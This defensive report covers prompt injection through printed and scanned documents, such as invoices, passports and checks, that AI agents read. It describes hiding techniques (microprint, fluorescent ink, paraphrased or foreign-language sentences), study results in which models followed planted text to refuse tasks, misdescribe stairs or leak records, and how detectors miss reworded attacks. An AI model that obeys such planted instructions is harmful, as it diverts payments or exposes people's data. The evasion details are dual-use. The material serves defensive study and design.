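An attack on paper can also scale if the attacker prints documents that other people submit. Like the dishonest ballot printer, someone who designs a standard form could add a sentence once and have thousands of applicants deliver it at their own expense. Someone would probably notice the sentence eventually, because it would be visible on every copy. Until then, applicants would look responsible for words they had not written, as RWA.io did when readers found hidden promotion in its report.

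## What can document examiners and human reviewers find?

Forensic document examiners study disputed papers for courts, police forces and companies, usually to determine whether someone has forged or altered them. An examiner with the original sheet and enough time could find almost any planted text, including some that an office scanner would miss. No office can examine thousands of pages a day this way, so clerks do the everyday checking, and they may look at each page for a few seconds or not at all.

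### How an examiner studies a sheet of paper

Examiners start with methods that leave the document unchanged, because they can't repeat a test that dissolves the ink. The order varies with the case, but magnification comes early. The Council of the European Union's *PRADO Glossary* (2022), written for people who check identity documents, describes two sizes of tiny security print. Miniprint is barely visible to the naked eye, and microprint often requires a jeweler's loupe. In some documents, rows of these letters form the lines people write on, so a reader could mistake a planted sentence of that size for a ruled line.

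A loupe would reveal an instruction printed in tiny letters, but an AI system might be unable to read it. At 300 dots per inch, a letter a quarter of a millimeter tall covers only three dots, while a letter one millimeter tall covers about twelve. Small print is therefore dangerous mainly at sizes that a person could also read by looking closely.

Magnification also shows words inside a background pattern. Passports and checks often have backgrounds of fine interlaced lines or repeated text, which make them harder to copy. Some include an anti-copy pattern, whose words are normally invisible but become legible when someone copies or scans the page. In the glossary's example, the word "COPIE" appears on the copy.

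A person can generally read whatever an office scanner can, but these patterns are an exception. In principle, a clerk holding the sheet could see a plain tinted background while the AI system received words from the scan. None of the experiments with printed instructions tested this. Existing patterns usually hide a short word in large letters, and the result depends on how the copier handles fine lines, so a whole sentence might not come through. A clerk who looked at the scan instead of the paper would see any words that appeared in it.

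Next, the examiner changes the direction of the light. A lamp at a shallow angle casts shadows that show raised ink, embossed letters and places where someone has scraped words away. A lamp behind the sheet shows patches and watermarks. SWGDOC, a working group that wrote standards for document examiners, defines a watermark as a local change in the structure or opacity of the paper. Either kind of light could reveal words formed in the paper without ink. An office scanner lights the page evenly from the front, so these words would normally not show up in the scan.

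Ordinary fluorescent ink has a visible color and glows under an ultraviolet lamp, but a fluorescent overprint is colorless until the lamp is on, like some of the signs in the smart-glasses study. Office scanners use visible light, so an AI system that reads their scans would probably miss an overprint, as a clerk would. Dedicated passport readers pose a greater risk because many also take ultraviolet and infrared pictures.

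Infrared light can distinguish two black inks that look identical to the eye, because one may stay dark while the other disappears. Forensic Science Simplified's *How It's Done* describes the video spectral comparator, an instrument that uses filtered light of different wavelengths to reveal writing that someone has added in a different ink, altered or removed. Filters can also bring out pale ink, such as pale yellow print, which looks dark under blue light.

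Comparing inks is most useful when someone adds a sentence to another person's document, such as a stolen check or a supplier's genuine invoice. If the sender prints the whole invoice at once, the planted sentence has the same ink and paper as everything else. An examiner would find no alteration, and only the meaning of the sentence would show that it was planted.

Examiners can also recover the grooves that a pen leaves in the sheets underneath. An electrostatic detection device charges the paper, and toner collects in the grooves. According to Forensic Science Simplified, this has worked through as many as seven sheets and on documents up to 60 years old. An office printer leaves no such grooves, so the method would rarely reveal a planted sentence. It might still help to trace the sender if someone had written a draft on the same pad.

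Finally, the examiner compares the document with genuine specimens. The Council of the European Union maintains a public register of travel and identity documents for this purpose, which banks and employers can use. No such register exists for invoices, but an accounts office usually has earlier ones from the same supplier. A sentence that was not on last month's invoice stands out whatever ink it is printed in, and checking for it needs no equipment. The comparison fails if the supplier is new, or if a form has contained the planted sentence since its first printing.

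| Method | Planted text it could reveal | What an ordinary office scan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Magnification | Tiny print, words in a background pattern | The words, if they are large enough |
| Slanting light | Embossed words, signs of erasure | Usually nothing |
| Light from behind | Words in a watermark, pasted patches | Usually nothing |
| Ultraviolet light | Colorless fluorescent ink | Usually nothing |
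| Infrared light and filters | Later additions, pale ink | The added words, and sometimes the pale ones |
| Electrostatic detection | Impressions of handwriting from another sheet | Nothing |
| Comparison with specimens | Any visible addition | The words |

Much of the equipment therefore finds text that an ordinary AI system would never receive. Finding it matters in a criminal investigation, but an office that only wants to protect its AI agent gains more from having someone read the page.

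### Inspection levels for passports

Passport makers expect most inspectors to have little time, so they design features for different kinds of inspection. Keesing Technologies' *Levels of Security Features* describes three levels:

- Level 1 features are visible or easy to feel, so anyone can check them quickly.
- Level 2 features require a trained inspector with simple equipment, such as a magnifier or an ultraviolet lamp.
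- Level 3 features require a forensic specialist.

Some documents also have features known only to the manufacturer.

The levels work because the inspector knows what a genuine passport should contain. A border guard looks for a particular hologram in a particular place and becomes suspicious if it is missing. A clerk looking for a planted instruction has the harder job of noticing something that should not be there, without knowing its wording or position.

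Plainly printed instructions need only a level 1 inspection, since anyone who reads the whole page will find them. Tiny print and fluorescent ink need level 2, and proving that a sentence in matching black ink was added later may need level 3. Few offices could afford to have many pages inspected at that level. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Minimum Training Requirements for Forensic Document Examiners* (2026) estimates that a trainee needs 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, to become competent. Specialists are therefore more useful for investigating pages already under suspicion than for screening the mail.

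### When only the image remains

American banks gave up much of the physical evidence on checks to process them faster. Since October 2004, a law known as Check 21 has let a bank stop a paper check on its way to the paying bank and send a printed reproduction, called a substitute check, instead. Banks can also agree to exchange only images. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Implementing the Check 21 Act* (2005) describes an informal survey of banks about the risks. Of the five risks listed, fraud received the highest rating, because an image may not show that someone has forged or altered the check. Once the bank has destroyed the original, no one can examine its watermarks or the texture of its paper.

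Banks commonly exchange check images in pure black and white at 200 or 240 dots per inch. A quarter-millimeter letter covers only two dots at the lower resolution, so microprint turns into a broken line. The image also doesn't show how an ink responds to infrared light or whether it is raised above the paper. Banks responded by developing security features that survive imaging, and the Chicago Fed noted that these would work best if banks shared them, so that the bank taking the deposit could check them.

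This loss is less serious for planted instructions than for forgery, because the AI system also works from an image. If the office keeps the image the system received, a reviewer can read every word that could have influenced it. The missing paper matters more when someone asks who added the words and when, especially in court. An office can still lose the words if it gives the AI system a color scan but stores only a black-and-white copy, since the conversion can erase pale print.

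### How often trained people make mistakes

The largest study of document examiners' accuracy tested them on handwriting. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues assigned 86 working examiners 100 comparisons each over about ten months. Each comparison included one sample by an unknown writer and up to five by a known writer, all as images at 300 pixels per inch. The examiner chose one of five answers, from "written" by the known writer to "not written", with "no conclusion" in the middle. When the writers were different people, the researchers had chosen them for their similar handwriting.

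| Examiners' answers | Same writer | Different writers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 54.0% | 29.6% |
| Correct but only "probably" | 34.3% | 47.8% |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| Wrong but only "probably" | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Wrong and definite | 1.1% | 3.1% |

In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (2022), the psychologist Kukucka objected to the 3.1% figure for wrongly naming a writer. Leaving out the comparisons that ended without a conclusion raises the rate to 3.6%, and also counting wrong "probably" answers as errors, as Kukucka argued for, raises it to about 9%. Hicklin and colleagues answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (2022) that their study also reports the rate without inconclusive answers, and that examiners say "probably" to signal weaker evidence. Both sides accept the counts but disagree about which answers to call errors.

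Examiners were often unaware of their mistakes. When they gave a definite answer that named the wrong writer, they had usually rated the comparison as easy or very easy. Eight of the 86 examiners made more than half of these errors. Formal training was associated with greater caution. The 63 examiners who had at least two years of training, and had not testified as experts before finishing it, gave definite answers 35% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. When they definitely named a writer, they were also right more often (95.2% against 89.6%).

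These error rates can't predict how often a clerk would overlook a planted sentence. The examiners knew which two pieces of writing to compare and had to decide who wrote them. A clerk has to notice a sentence, usually a printed one, and see that it doesn't belong. The study also left out the second examiner who normally verifies a conclusion. It doesn't show how much examining the original paper would have helped, because the researchers abandoned an optional test with physical documents when too few people took part.

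The benefit of letting people say "I can't tell" may carry over better. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* describes an experiment by Bird and colleagues on telling genuine handwriting from disguised handwriting. Professionals were wrong in 4% of trials and novices in 12%, but professionals also declined to decide more often, in 23% of trials compared with 8%. Clerks who can only approve or reject an invoice may approve one with a puzzling sentence. Being able to pass it easily to a colleague gives them a reason to mention the sentence.

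Passport work is closer to routine office work. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, tested 30 officers at their desks in Sydney. Each officer had ten seconds to compare a student's face with a photo on a laptop. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. The task was easier than real passport checks in some ways, because the photos were only a few days old and the researchers had to choose each impostor from a small, varied group of students.

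The officers tested across the study had worked in the job for more than eight years on average, but those with more experience were no more accurate. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers scored 79.2%, about the same as the general population's 81.3%. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely learn whether their decisions were right. A clerk who approves invoices also rarely hears about a planted sentence that got through, so experience may not make the clerk better at spotting one.

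The 14% figure doesn't apply to spotting planted text, because matching unfamiliar faces is harder than reading ordinary print. Some officers made no errors, and White and colleagues recommend choosing staff for their face-matching ability. Nobody has shown that people with this ability are also good at noticing stray text.

Checking a machine's suggestions can be harder still. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* tested passport officers who used such software every day, checking an average of 60 lists of possible matches. They made errors on about half of the lists and did no better than untrained students. Comparing extracted fields with a page is easier than comparing faces. But a clerk who checks whether the amount on the screen matches the amount on the page doesn't need to read a sentence planted at the bottom, and so may miss it.

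### Why people miss rare things

In most of these tests, about half of the items were fraudulent or mismatched. But planted instructions on paper are presumably very rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% of trials did.

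Psychologists explain this with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell targets from harmless items (sensitivity, d′) from how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target (criterion, c). In the standard model,

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2) and false alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. Take a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3. With a neutral criterion of 0, the reviewer misses 6.7% of planted sentences and wrongly flags 6.7% of harmless documents. If the criterion rises to 1, the reviewer misses 31% but wrongly flags only 0.6%. The reviewer's eyesight and knowledge are the same in both cases.

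A stricter criterion saves work by reducing false alarms. If one document in 10,000 contains a planted sentence, a reviewer with a neutral criterion flags about 668 harmless documents per 10,000 read, while a reviewer with the stricter criterion flags about 62. A clerk who has seen only innocent odd remarks on invoices for months may be responding sensibly by querying fewer of them.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true average may be somewhat smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger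 effects than large ones, and fewer than half of the eligible results had enough data to include.

The effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there probably taught them to expect nothing. Office reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them than for participants in many laboratory studies.

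The people in the experiments knew what they were looking for, while a clerk may never have heard of planted instructions and will probably miss them more often. But a full sentence in ordinary type is easier to notice than a weapon in an X-ray of a crowded bag. Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analyzed also had targets in 2–5% of trials, far more often than an office is likely to see a planted sentence. Based on the experiments, it is reasonable to expect a substantial number of misses, but we can't use them to estimate a rate for stray text.

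Simple remedies have mostly not worked well. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only inserting short periods with many targets and feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to the work was no better than having two people screen every case. An office could still add invoices containing harmless test sentences to its queue, at least to measure how many its clerks catch.

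It could also ask clerks whether the page contains any text unrelated to the bill, so that they have to look for it. Clerks who are asked only to confirm the amount can do so correctly without reading the rest of the page. This change seems likely to help, though none of these experiments tested it.

### Inspecting only the large amounts

Banks long ago limited human inspection to the largest checks. A booklet announced by the US bank regulator OCC (1996) advised banks to look for inconsistent handwriting and signs of erasure, but looking takes time. In Leary and Fry's figures, inspecting only the checks above a threshold amount, about 2% of them, still covered most of the money. Thieves who knew the threshold could stay below it, but they would have needed many small checks to steal a large sum.

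The same calculation applies to offices that use AI agents. If an office receives 5,000 documents a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all takes about 42 hours of staff time, and reading 2% of them takes 50 minutes.

However, an amount threshold works for checks because a bad check normally can't cost the bank more than the amount written on it. The amount on a document doesn't limit the loss from a planted instruction. A sentence on the $1,480 invoice could ask the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, which would divert later and much larger payments. The passport in TrendAI's test had no amount, and the loss was other customers' personal data. For these documents, it makes more sense to choose what people review based on what the agent is about to do, so that a person reviews a change of bank details even when the invoice is small.

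The amount that triggers a review also shouldn't come only from the agent. If the agent follows a planted instruction to record a lower figure, the invoice can fall below the review threshold. The office loses little on that payment if it pays the lower figure, but it misses the chance to see the planted sentence, which may have contained other instructions.

Reviewing a random sample as well would stop attackers from knowing which documents are safe. It does little against a single letter. If an office reads 2% of its documents at random and its reviewers miss 30% of planted sentences, the chance of catching any one letter is 1.4%. A sentence on a standard form is much easier to catch, because the office receives it again and again. With 200 copies, the chance of catching at least one is

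1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

This assumes that each reviewer independently has a chance of noticing the sentence. If it looks like ordinary small print, they may all overlook it for the same reason, and the real chance that at least one of them notices it would be lower.

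## How well can software detect a planted instruction?

Software can check every page before the agent reads it, while few offices could afford to pay people to do the same. The best detectors catch most planted instructions of the kinds their developers trained them on. They do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, and they flag some harmless documents. Researchers have tested them mostly on web pages, emails and database records, and hardly at all on scanned paper.

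### Scoring the words

The most common detector is a text classifier, a small language model trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. It scores the extracted text from 0 to 1 on how likely the text is to contain a planted instruction. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software drops the text or flags it for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

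Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen such detectors on the text that agents get back from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank transactions. Liu ran the tools with no attack present, so all the text was harmless. At their default thresholds, some detectors flagged none of it, while one flagged more than 90% of the customer-service records. PIGuard, one of the fifteen, gave its highest possible score to a message that only confirmed a password change.

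Liu then set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless text, and measured the percentage of planted instructions it caught. These are the results for five of the detectors:

| Detector | Emails, tables and code | Office, travel and banking records | Customer-service records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
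| Wolf Defender | 3.5 | 73.8 | 90.8 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |

An office that chose a detector by the first column would buy PIGuard, which did worst of the five in the second. Liu found an explanation in PIGuard's training data, which included more than a thousand complete texts from the same source as the first test. The data also included most of the attack sentences from the customer-service test, but as short, separate prompts. When those sentences appeared inside customer-service records, PIGuard caught them no more often than attack sentences that weren't in its training data. Text from a scanned invoice, with its misread letters and jumbled columns, resembles none of the three test sets, so an office would have to test a detector on its own scans.

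Planted instructions that sound like ordinary business notes are especially hard to catch. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) gave three detectors harmful and harmless-sounding instructions, both on their own and inside documents. The detectors reacted to harmful wording, not to whether an instruction belonged in the document. Across several kinds of attack, they missed between 1% and 97% of attempts. They gave the missed attacks average scores of about 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

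*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested detection software on 50 business documents generated by a language model, 30 of which contained paraphrased planted instructions. One detector with a perfect score on an earlier test found none of the 30. A combination of methods found 22, and its reported scores imply that it also flagged two of the 20 harmless documents.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded 84 hostile comments to remove explicit instructions. PromptArmor, a method that asks GPT-4o whether a text contains a malicious instruction, caught 70% of the original comments and 36% of the reworded ones. The paper's main results give 61% for the original comments, so the true drop may be smaller.

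Detectors also flag harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks, a problem that *PIDS-Bench* (2026) discusses. Business mail is full of legitimate commands, and some resemble attacks, such as a customer's request to "please disregard my previous letter".

A text classifier may miss a planted instruction in a foreign language. OCR software set up for English may turn a Chinese sentence into nonsense, which leaves the classifier nothing useful to score, while a vision-language model reads the sentence directly from the page. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with planted instructions, most of them from live websites. In 24.4% of the pages, the instruction and the page had no language in common. An office could therefore treat an unexpected language as a warning sign, although one with many foreign suppliers would get many false alarms.

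All these catch rates come from fixed sets of attacks, and Liu notes that an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower them further.

### Blurring suspicious text

Instead of rejecting a whole document, software can hide the suspicious part and pass on the rest. Li and colleagues built a defense of this kind, TaCo-Guard, for their smart-glasses experiments. It works in four steps:

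1. An OCR program finds each region of text in the photograph and reads it.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a hostile instruction.
3. The software blurs every region with a score above 0.7.
4. The vision-language model receives the blurred photograph and answers the user's question.

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with and without TaCo-Guard, for four of the six tasks, in bright light and within two meters.

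| Model | Refusing to describe the scene | Wrong exit direction | Stairs described as flat | Disparaging a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 → 0 | 0 | 23 → 4 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 → 12 | 0 | 62 → 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 → 4 | 23 → 0 | 88 → 8 | 77 → 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 → 0 | 54 → 8 | 0 | 92 → 4 |
| GPT-4o | 35 → 4 | 0 | 62 → 12 | 54 → 8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 12 | 100 → 15 | 69 → 4 |

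Across all twelve models, the average fell from 34% to 4% for refusals and from 49% to 8% for stairs. Each rate probably comes from only 26 photographs, so the difference between 4% and 8% is one photograph. But the reductions are too large and consistent to be chance.

Li and colleagues don't report how often TaCo-Guard blurs harmless text. They say its effect on ordinary use is limited, but acknowledge that too much blurring could remove useful information. That risk is greater on an invoice than in a hallway, where the model can still describe the stairs if the software blurs a sign. Nearly everything useful on an invoice is text, and the payment instructions are among the text most likely to look like a command. The office would at least notice a missing account number, but it would have no such clue if a planted sentence got past the filter.

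TaCo-Guard also depends on its OCR program to find the text and its scoring model to recognize it as hostile, so a sentence that sounds like a business note may remain sharp. The scoring model is itself a language model, and Biswas points out that a model used this way might follow instructions in the text it is scoring, a weakness that simple classifiers don't have.

The researchers also tried a detector that compares the vision-language model's internal representation of the original photograph with its representation of TaCo-Guard's blurred version. Where the two differ unusually strongly, the detector moves the original's representation toward the blurred one. On the exit-direction task, this lowered the attack's success rate from 35% to 8% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 4% to 0% on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. TaCo-Guard alone produced the same figures, so the detector added no benefit in this test. The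 detector also can't find anything that TaCo-Guard failed to blur, and it needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give their customers.

Another approach replaces text instead of blurring it. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) finds the text that most affects a model's answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the answers agree. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1%, which appear to be the shares of misled answers that the method corrected and of correct answers that it made wrong. The method suits pictures in which the text is a distraction. It is less suited to invoices, where the text that most affects the answer is usually the amount.

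### Comparing two readings

Software can also look for a planted instruction without judging its wording, by reading the same document in two ways and checking for differences.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) looks for planted instructions in the hidden text of PDFs. The program first searches the file's text for passages similar to any of ten phrases typical of planted instructions. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page as a person would see it, runs OCR on the image, and lists any words that are in the file but not in the image.

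Murray ran it on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference and got three false alarms, all caused by OCR errors, two on letters from outside the English alphabet and one on very small type. The program also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, including 65 CVs. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray had found many of the documents by searching the web for well-known attack phrases, some of which were on the program's list. A hidden sentence that resembled nothing on the list would never reach the comparison step. Howard's extra algebra problem might have passed undetected for that reason.

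*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) shows that it helps to examine the file as well as its words. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, caught only 25% of hidden instructions from the extracted text alone. A detector that also used how the PDF placed and displayed its text caught 971 of 973, with 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. The researchers generated all the files with the same software, which made the task easier than it would be with real mail. The detector also did worse than guessing on one hiding technique left out of its training data, giving the altered file a higher score than its harmless twin only 42% of the time.

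These methods are useful for PDFs that suppliers send, but not for paper, because a scanned letter's text layer matches the page even if the page contains a planted instruction. Murray's program is also designed to ignore visible instructions.

Running two OCR programs on the same scan can reveal adversarial examples, because an alteration that fools one program often fails on another. However, the attack on check-reading software sometimes fooled two models at once. Comparing the programs' output would not flag a plainly printed instruction, because both would read it correctly.

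Scanning a page under both ordinary and ultraviolet light would reveal words in colorless fluorescent ink, which would appear only in the ultraviolet reading. Few offices have the equipment, and genuine passports also contain fluorescent print. An instruction in ordinary black ink would appear in both readings. Comparing the page with the same supplier's earlier invoices is the comparison most likely to expose it. Software could do this for every document, but none of these studies tested it.

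A detector can also give different results for different versions of the same page. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on each web page in three text formats. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, detected 73.7% of attacks in its best format, and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three counted. But extra checks also produce extra false alarms. When Liu, Wang and colleagues combined five text detectors, the combined false alarm rate was nearly the sum of the separate rates.

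### Tests on pictures of pages

Chen and colleagues also tested five detectors on screenshots of whole web pages. The catch rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false alarm rates in their paper.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
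| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

This is an outside test of the four general-purpose models, which are small and cheap, but not of BrowseSafe-Guard. Several of the researchers work at Perplexity, which makes AI search and browsing products, and they trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pages from the same collection. The paper reports results for the strongest models on page text but not on screenshots. On text, GPT-6 Astra flagged 14–15% of harmless pages and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4–5%.

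The same study found that a model may recognize a planted instruction when asked to look for one, yet follow it while doing another task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an instruction, it had flagged the same page in a separate test. An office can therefore catch some planted instructions that the model would otherwise follow by running detection as a separate step, even with the same model.

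*WAInjectBench*, an academic study, tested older detectors. GPT-4o caught 75–94% of the screenshots in which the planted text was visible, depending on the attack, and flagged only about 0.3% of harmless ones. It caught almost none of the images with imperceptible changes to their pixels. When the planted text was in a pop-up box, text classifiers caught about 1% at most, while GPT-4o caught 75% from the picture, probably because the box looked out of place. A sentence planted in an invoice in the same font as the rest would not stand out that way.

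None of these tests used scanned paper, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian say theirs does not cover it. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) used images of documents. Giving the model a filtered OCR transcript alongside the page reduced successful attacks on three 2026 models, but 19–46% of attacks still succeeded.

### Five thousand false alarms

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms when planted instructions are rare. Suppose an office receives a million documents, ten of which contain one. A detector that catches 95% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%, finds nine or ten. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless documents. The share of alarms that are real is

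πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of documents with a planted instruction, t is the catch rate and f is the false alarm rate. Here that is 0.0019, or about one alarm in 527.

The detector is still useful because it reduces how much people have to read. At 30 seconds per document, reviewers would need more than 8,000 hours to read all one million documents, and about 42 hours to read only the flagged ones. But they would be looking for something very rare, and people are bad at that. If they missed 30% of the planted instructions in the flagged documents, the office would find six or seven of the ten.

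The 0.5% also has to apply to whole documents. Many detectors score a page in pieces, and one false alarm on any piece flags the page. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that a rate of 2.5% per piece becomes 15.5% for a web page with an average of 6.7 pieces. For an invoice with 30 lines and a false alarm rate of 0.5% per line, the rate for the whole invoice is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰ ≈ 0.14

if the errors are independent. That means about 140,000 false alarms per million invoices.

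An office can greatly reduce this number by checking only the fields that should hold a name or a number. An ordinary program can test whether a due date is a date, whether a total is a number, and whether a supplier's name is on the list of known suppliers. No sentence belongs in those fields, whatever its tone or language, so the program doesn't need to detect hostility.

Suppose, for illustration, that this check wrongly flags one document in 10,000 and that three of the ten planted instructions put stray words in one of the fields.

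| Check | False alarms per million | Planted instructions caught | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page, 0.5% per document | 5,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 527 |
| Each of 30 lines, 0.5% per line | 140,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 14,700 |
| Name and number fields only | 100 | 3 | 1 in 34 |

The narrow check produces few enough alarms for the office to investigate properly, but it misses seven of the ten planted instructions. OCR errors could also push its false alarms well above 100, since an account number with a zero misread as the letter O would fail the test. Those alarms would still be useful, because the office needs to correct such errors anyway.

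In TrendAI's passport test, a check of this kind could have stopped the leak from reaching the attacker. Other customers' records would not have matched any entry on a list of passport authorities, so the program could have rejected them before the verification page displayed them. The agent would already have looked up the records by then. The check also fails if a planted instruction makes the agent replace one valid entry with another, such as a supplier's bank account number with a thief's, because both have the same format.

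## What limits the damage when detection fails?

Detectors and reviewers will miss some planted instructions, so an office also has to limit what a missed one can do. Banks and passport authorities faced a similar problem when forgeries became too good to recognize by eye, and began comparing documents with information a forger couldn't change by altering the paper.

### A list of genuine checks

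Quina's *Washed Away* describes a Missouri court case in which a criminal obtained a picture of a genuine check, changed the payee and amount on a computer, and printed it on ordinary blank check paper. The fake appeared to have the customer's real signature and would probably have passed a normal inspection.

Positive pay, a bank service, can catch an altered or counterfeit check without anyone studying the paper. A business sends its bank a list of the checks it has issued, and the bank compares each incoming check with the list. According to Citi's *What is Check Positive Pay?*, the bank pays the checks that match and asks the business about any that don't. The method works equally well on both kinds of fraud, because a check for $7,480 doesn't match a listed amount of $1,480 whether it was altered or counterfeited.

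The protection depends on which details the bank compares. The standard service in U.S. Bank's *A Guide to Payments Fraud Solutions* compares the account number, check number and amount. If a thief changed only the payee's name on a stolen check, the check would pass all three comparisons. The bank also offers Payee Positive Pay, which it describes as the most effective protection.

Customers also have to respond when the bank finds a mismatch. Fidelity Bank (2021) sets a daily deadline and a default for customers who miss it, either returning the check or paying it. If the default is to pay, a bad check can go through because a clerk is on vacation. Quina adds that some businesses don't use positive pay because of its cost and paperwork.

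A match shows only that the business issued the check. If an AI agent issues one because of a planted instruction on an invoice, the check will be on the list with the correct number, amount and payee. Before issuing a check, the office therefore needs to compare the invoice with a purchase order that someone created before the invoice arrived. This comparison offers little protection if the agent that reads invoices can also edit purchase orders.

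### Check digits in a passport

At the bottom of a passport's photo page are two lines of capital letters, digits and filler marks, called the machine-readable zone. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets their format in a standard called Doc 9303. Some entries, such as the date of birth, end with a check digit, as a bank's routing number does. ICAO's *Specifications Common to all MRTDs* (machine-readable travel documents) gives the example of July 27, 1952, which a passport shows as 520727. The software multiplies the digits by 7, 3 and 1 in turn and adds the results:

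| Digit | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Result | 35 | 6 | 0 | 49 | 6 | 7 |

The sum is 103. Dividing it by 10 leaves a remainder of 3, so the passport shows 5207273. If a scanner misread the 5 as a 6, the sum would be 110 and the remainder 0, which would reveal the error.

This method catches any misreading of one digit as another, but it misses some other mistakes. Swapping the last two digits of the example gives 520772, which has a sum of 113 and the same check digit. A program that also checked that the date was possible would catch this mistake, since no month has 72 days.

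In passport check digit calculations, the letters A to Z count as 10 to 35. U counts as 30, so software that misreads a zero as a U gets the same check digit. Berghaus and colleagues found that models made this mistake in bank account numbers.

A correct check digit suggests that the software read the characters correctly but, as with routing numbers, it doesn't show who printed them. ICAO describes genuine passports in which the date of birth in the machine-readable zone differed from the one printed above it, so a mismatch doesn't prove forgery.

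### The signature in the chip

Electronic passports also have a chip that contains the machine-readable zone and a photo of the holder, with a digital signature from the issuing state. The state creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. ICAO calls this check passive authentication. It has three main steps:

1. The reader calculates a short code, called a hash, from each group of data on the chip and compares it with the hashes in a signed file, also on the chip.
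2. It checks the signature on that file with the public key of the office that signed it.
3. It checks that the issuing state approved that key, using a certificate from the state that the reader's operator already trusts.

If a forger changed a single letter of the holder's name, the hash would no longer match. They could calculate a new hash but couldn't sign it without the secret key.

ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015) requires passive authentication and describes two optional checks that cover some of what it misses.

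| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passive authentication | The state signed the data, and nobody has changed it since | The chip could be an exact copy or come from another passport |
| Comparing the chip with the printed lines | The data in the chip belongs with the page | Both could be exact copies |
| Active authentication | The chip is the original | Someone other than the holder could be presenting the passport |

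In active authentication, the reader sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key that a copied chip wouldn't have. But ICAO notes that many states do not yet perform passive or active authentication.

A bank that reads a passport's chip can take the customer's name, passport number and date of birth from signed data, without having a language model read the page. A sentence planted on the page would not be in that data. If the bank accepts an uploaded picture of the passport instead, it has no chip to check.

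Most letters and invoices have no digital signature, and a signature shows only where a document came from. If a dishonest employee of a genuine supplier planted an instruction in an invoice before the company signed it, the signature would be valid and the instruction could still work.

### Closing the privilege gap

As well as checking the facts in a document, the office has to reduce the gap between the permissions of the person submitting it and those of the agent reading it, because a planted instruction can work even if every fact is true. The instruction can at most give its author the use of the agent's permissions, so it gains the author little if the agent can do no more than the author already could.

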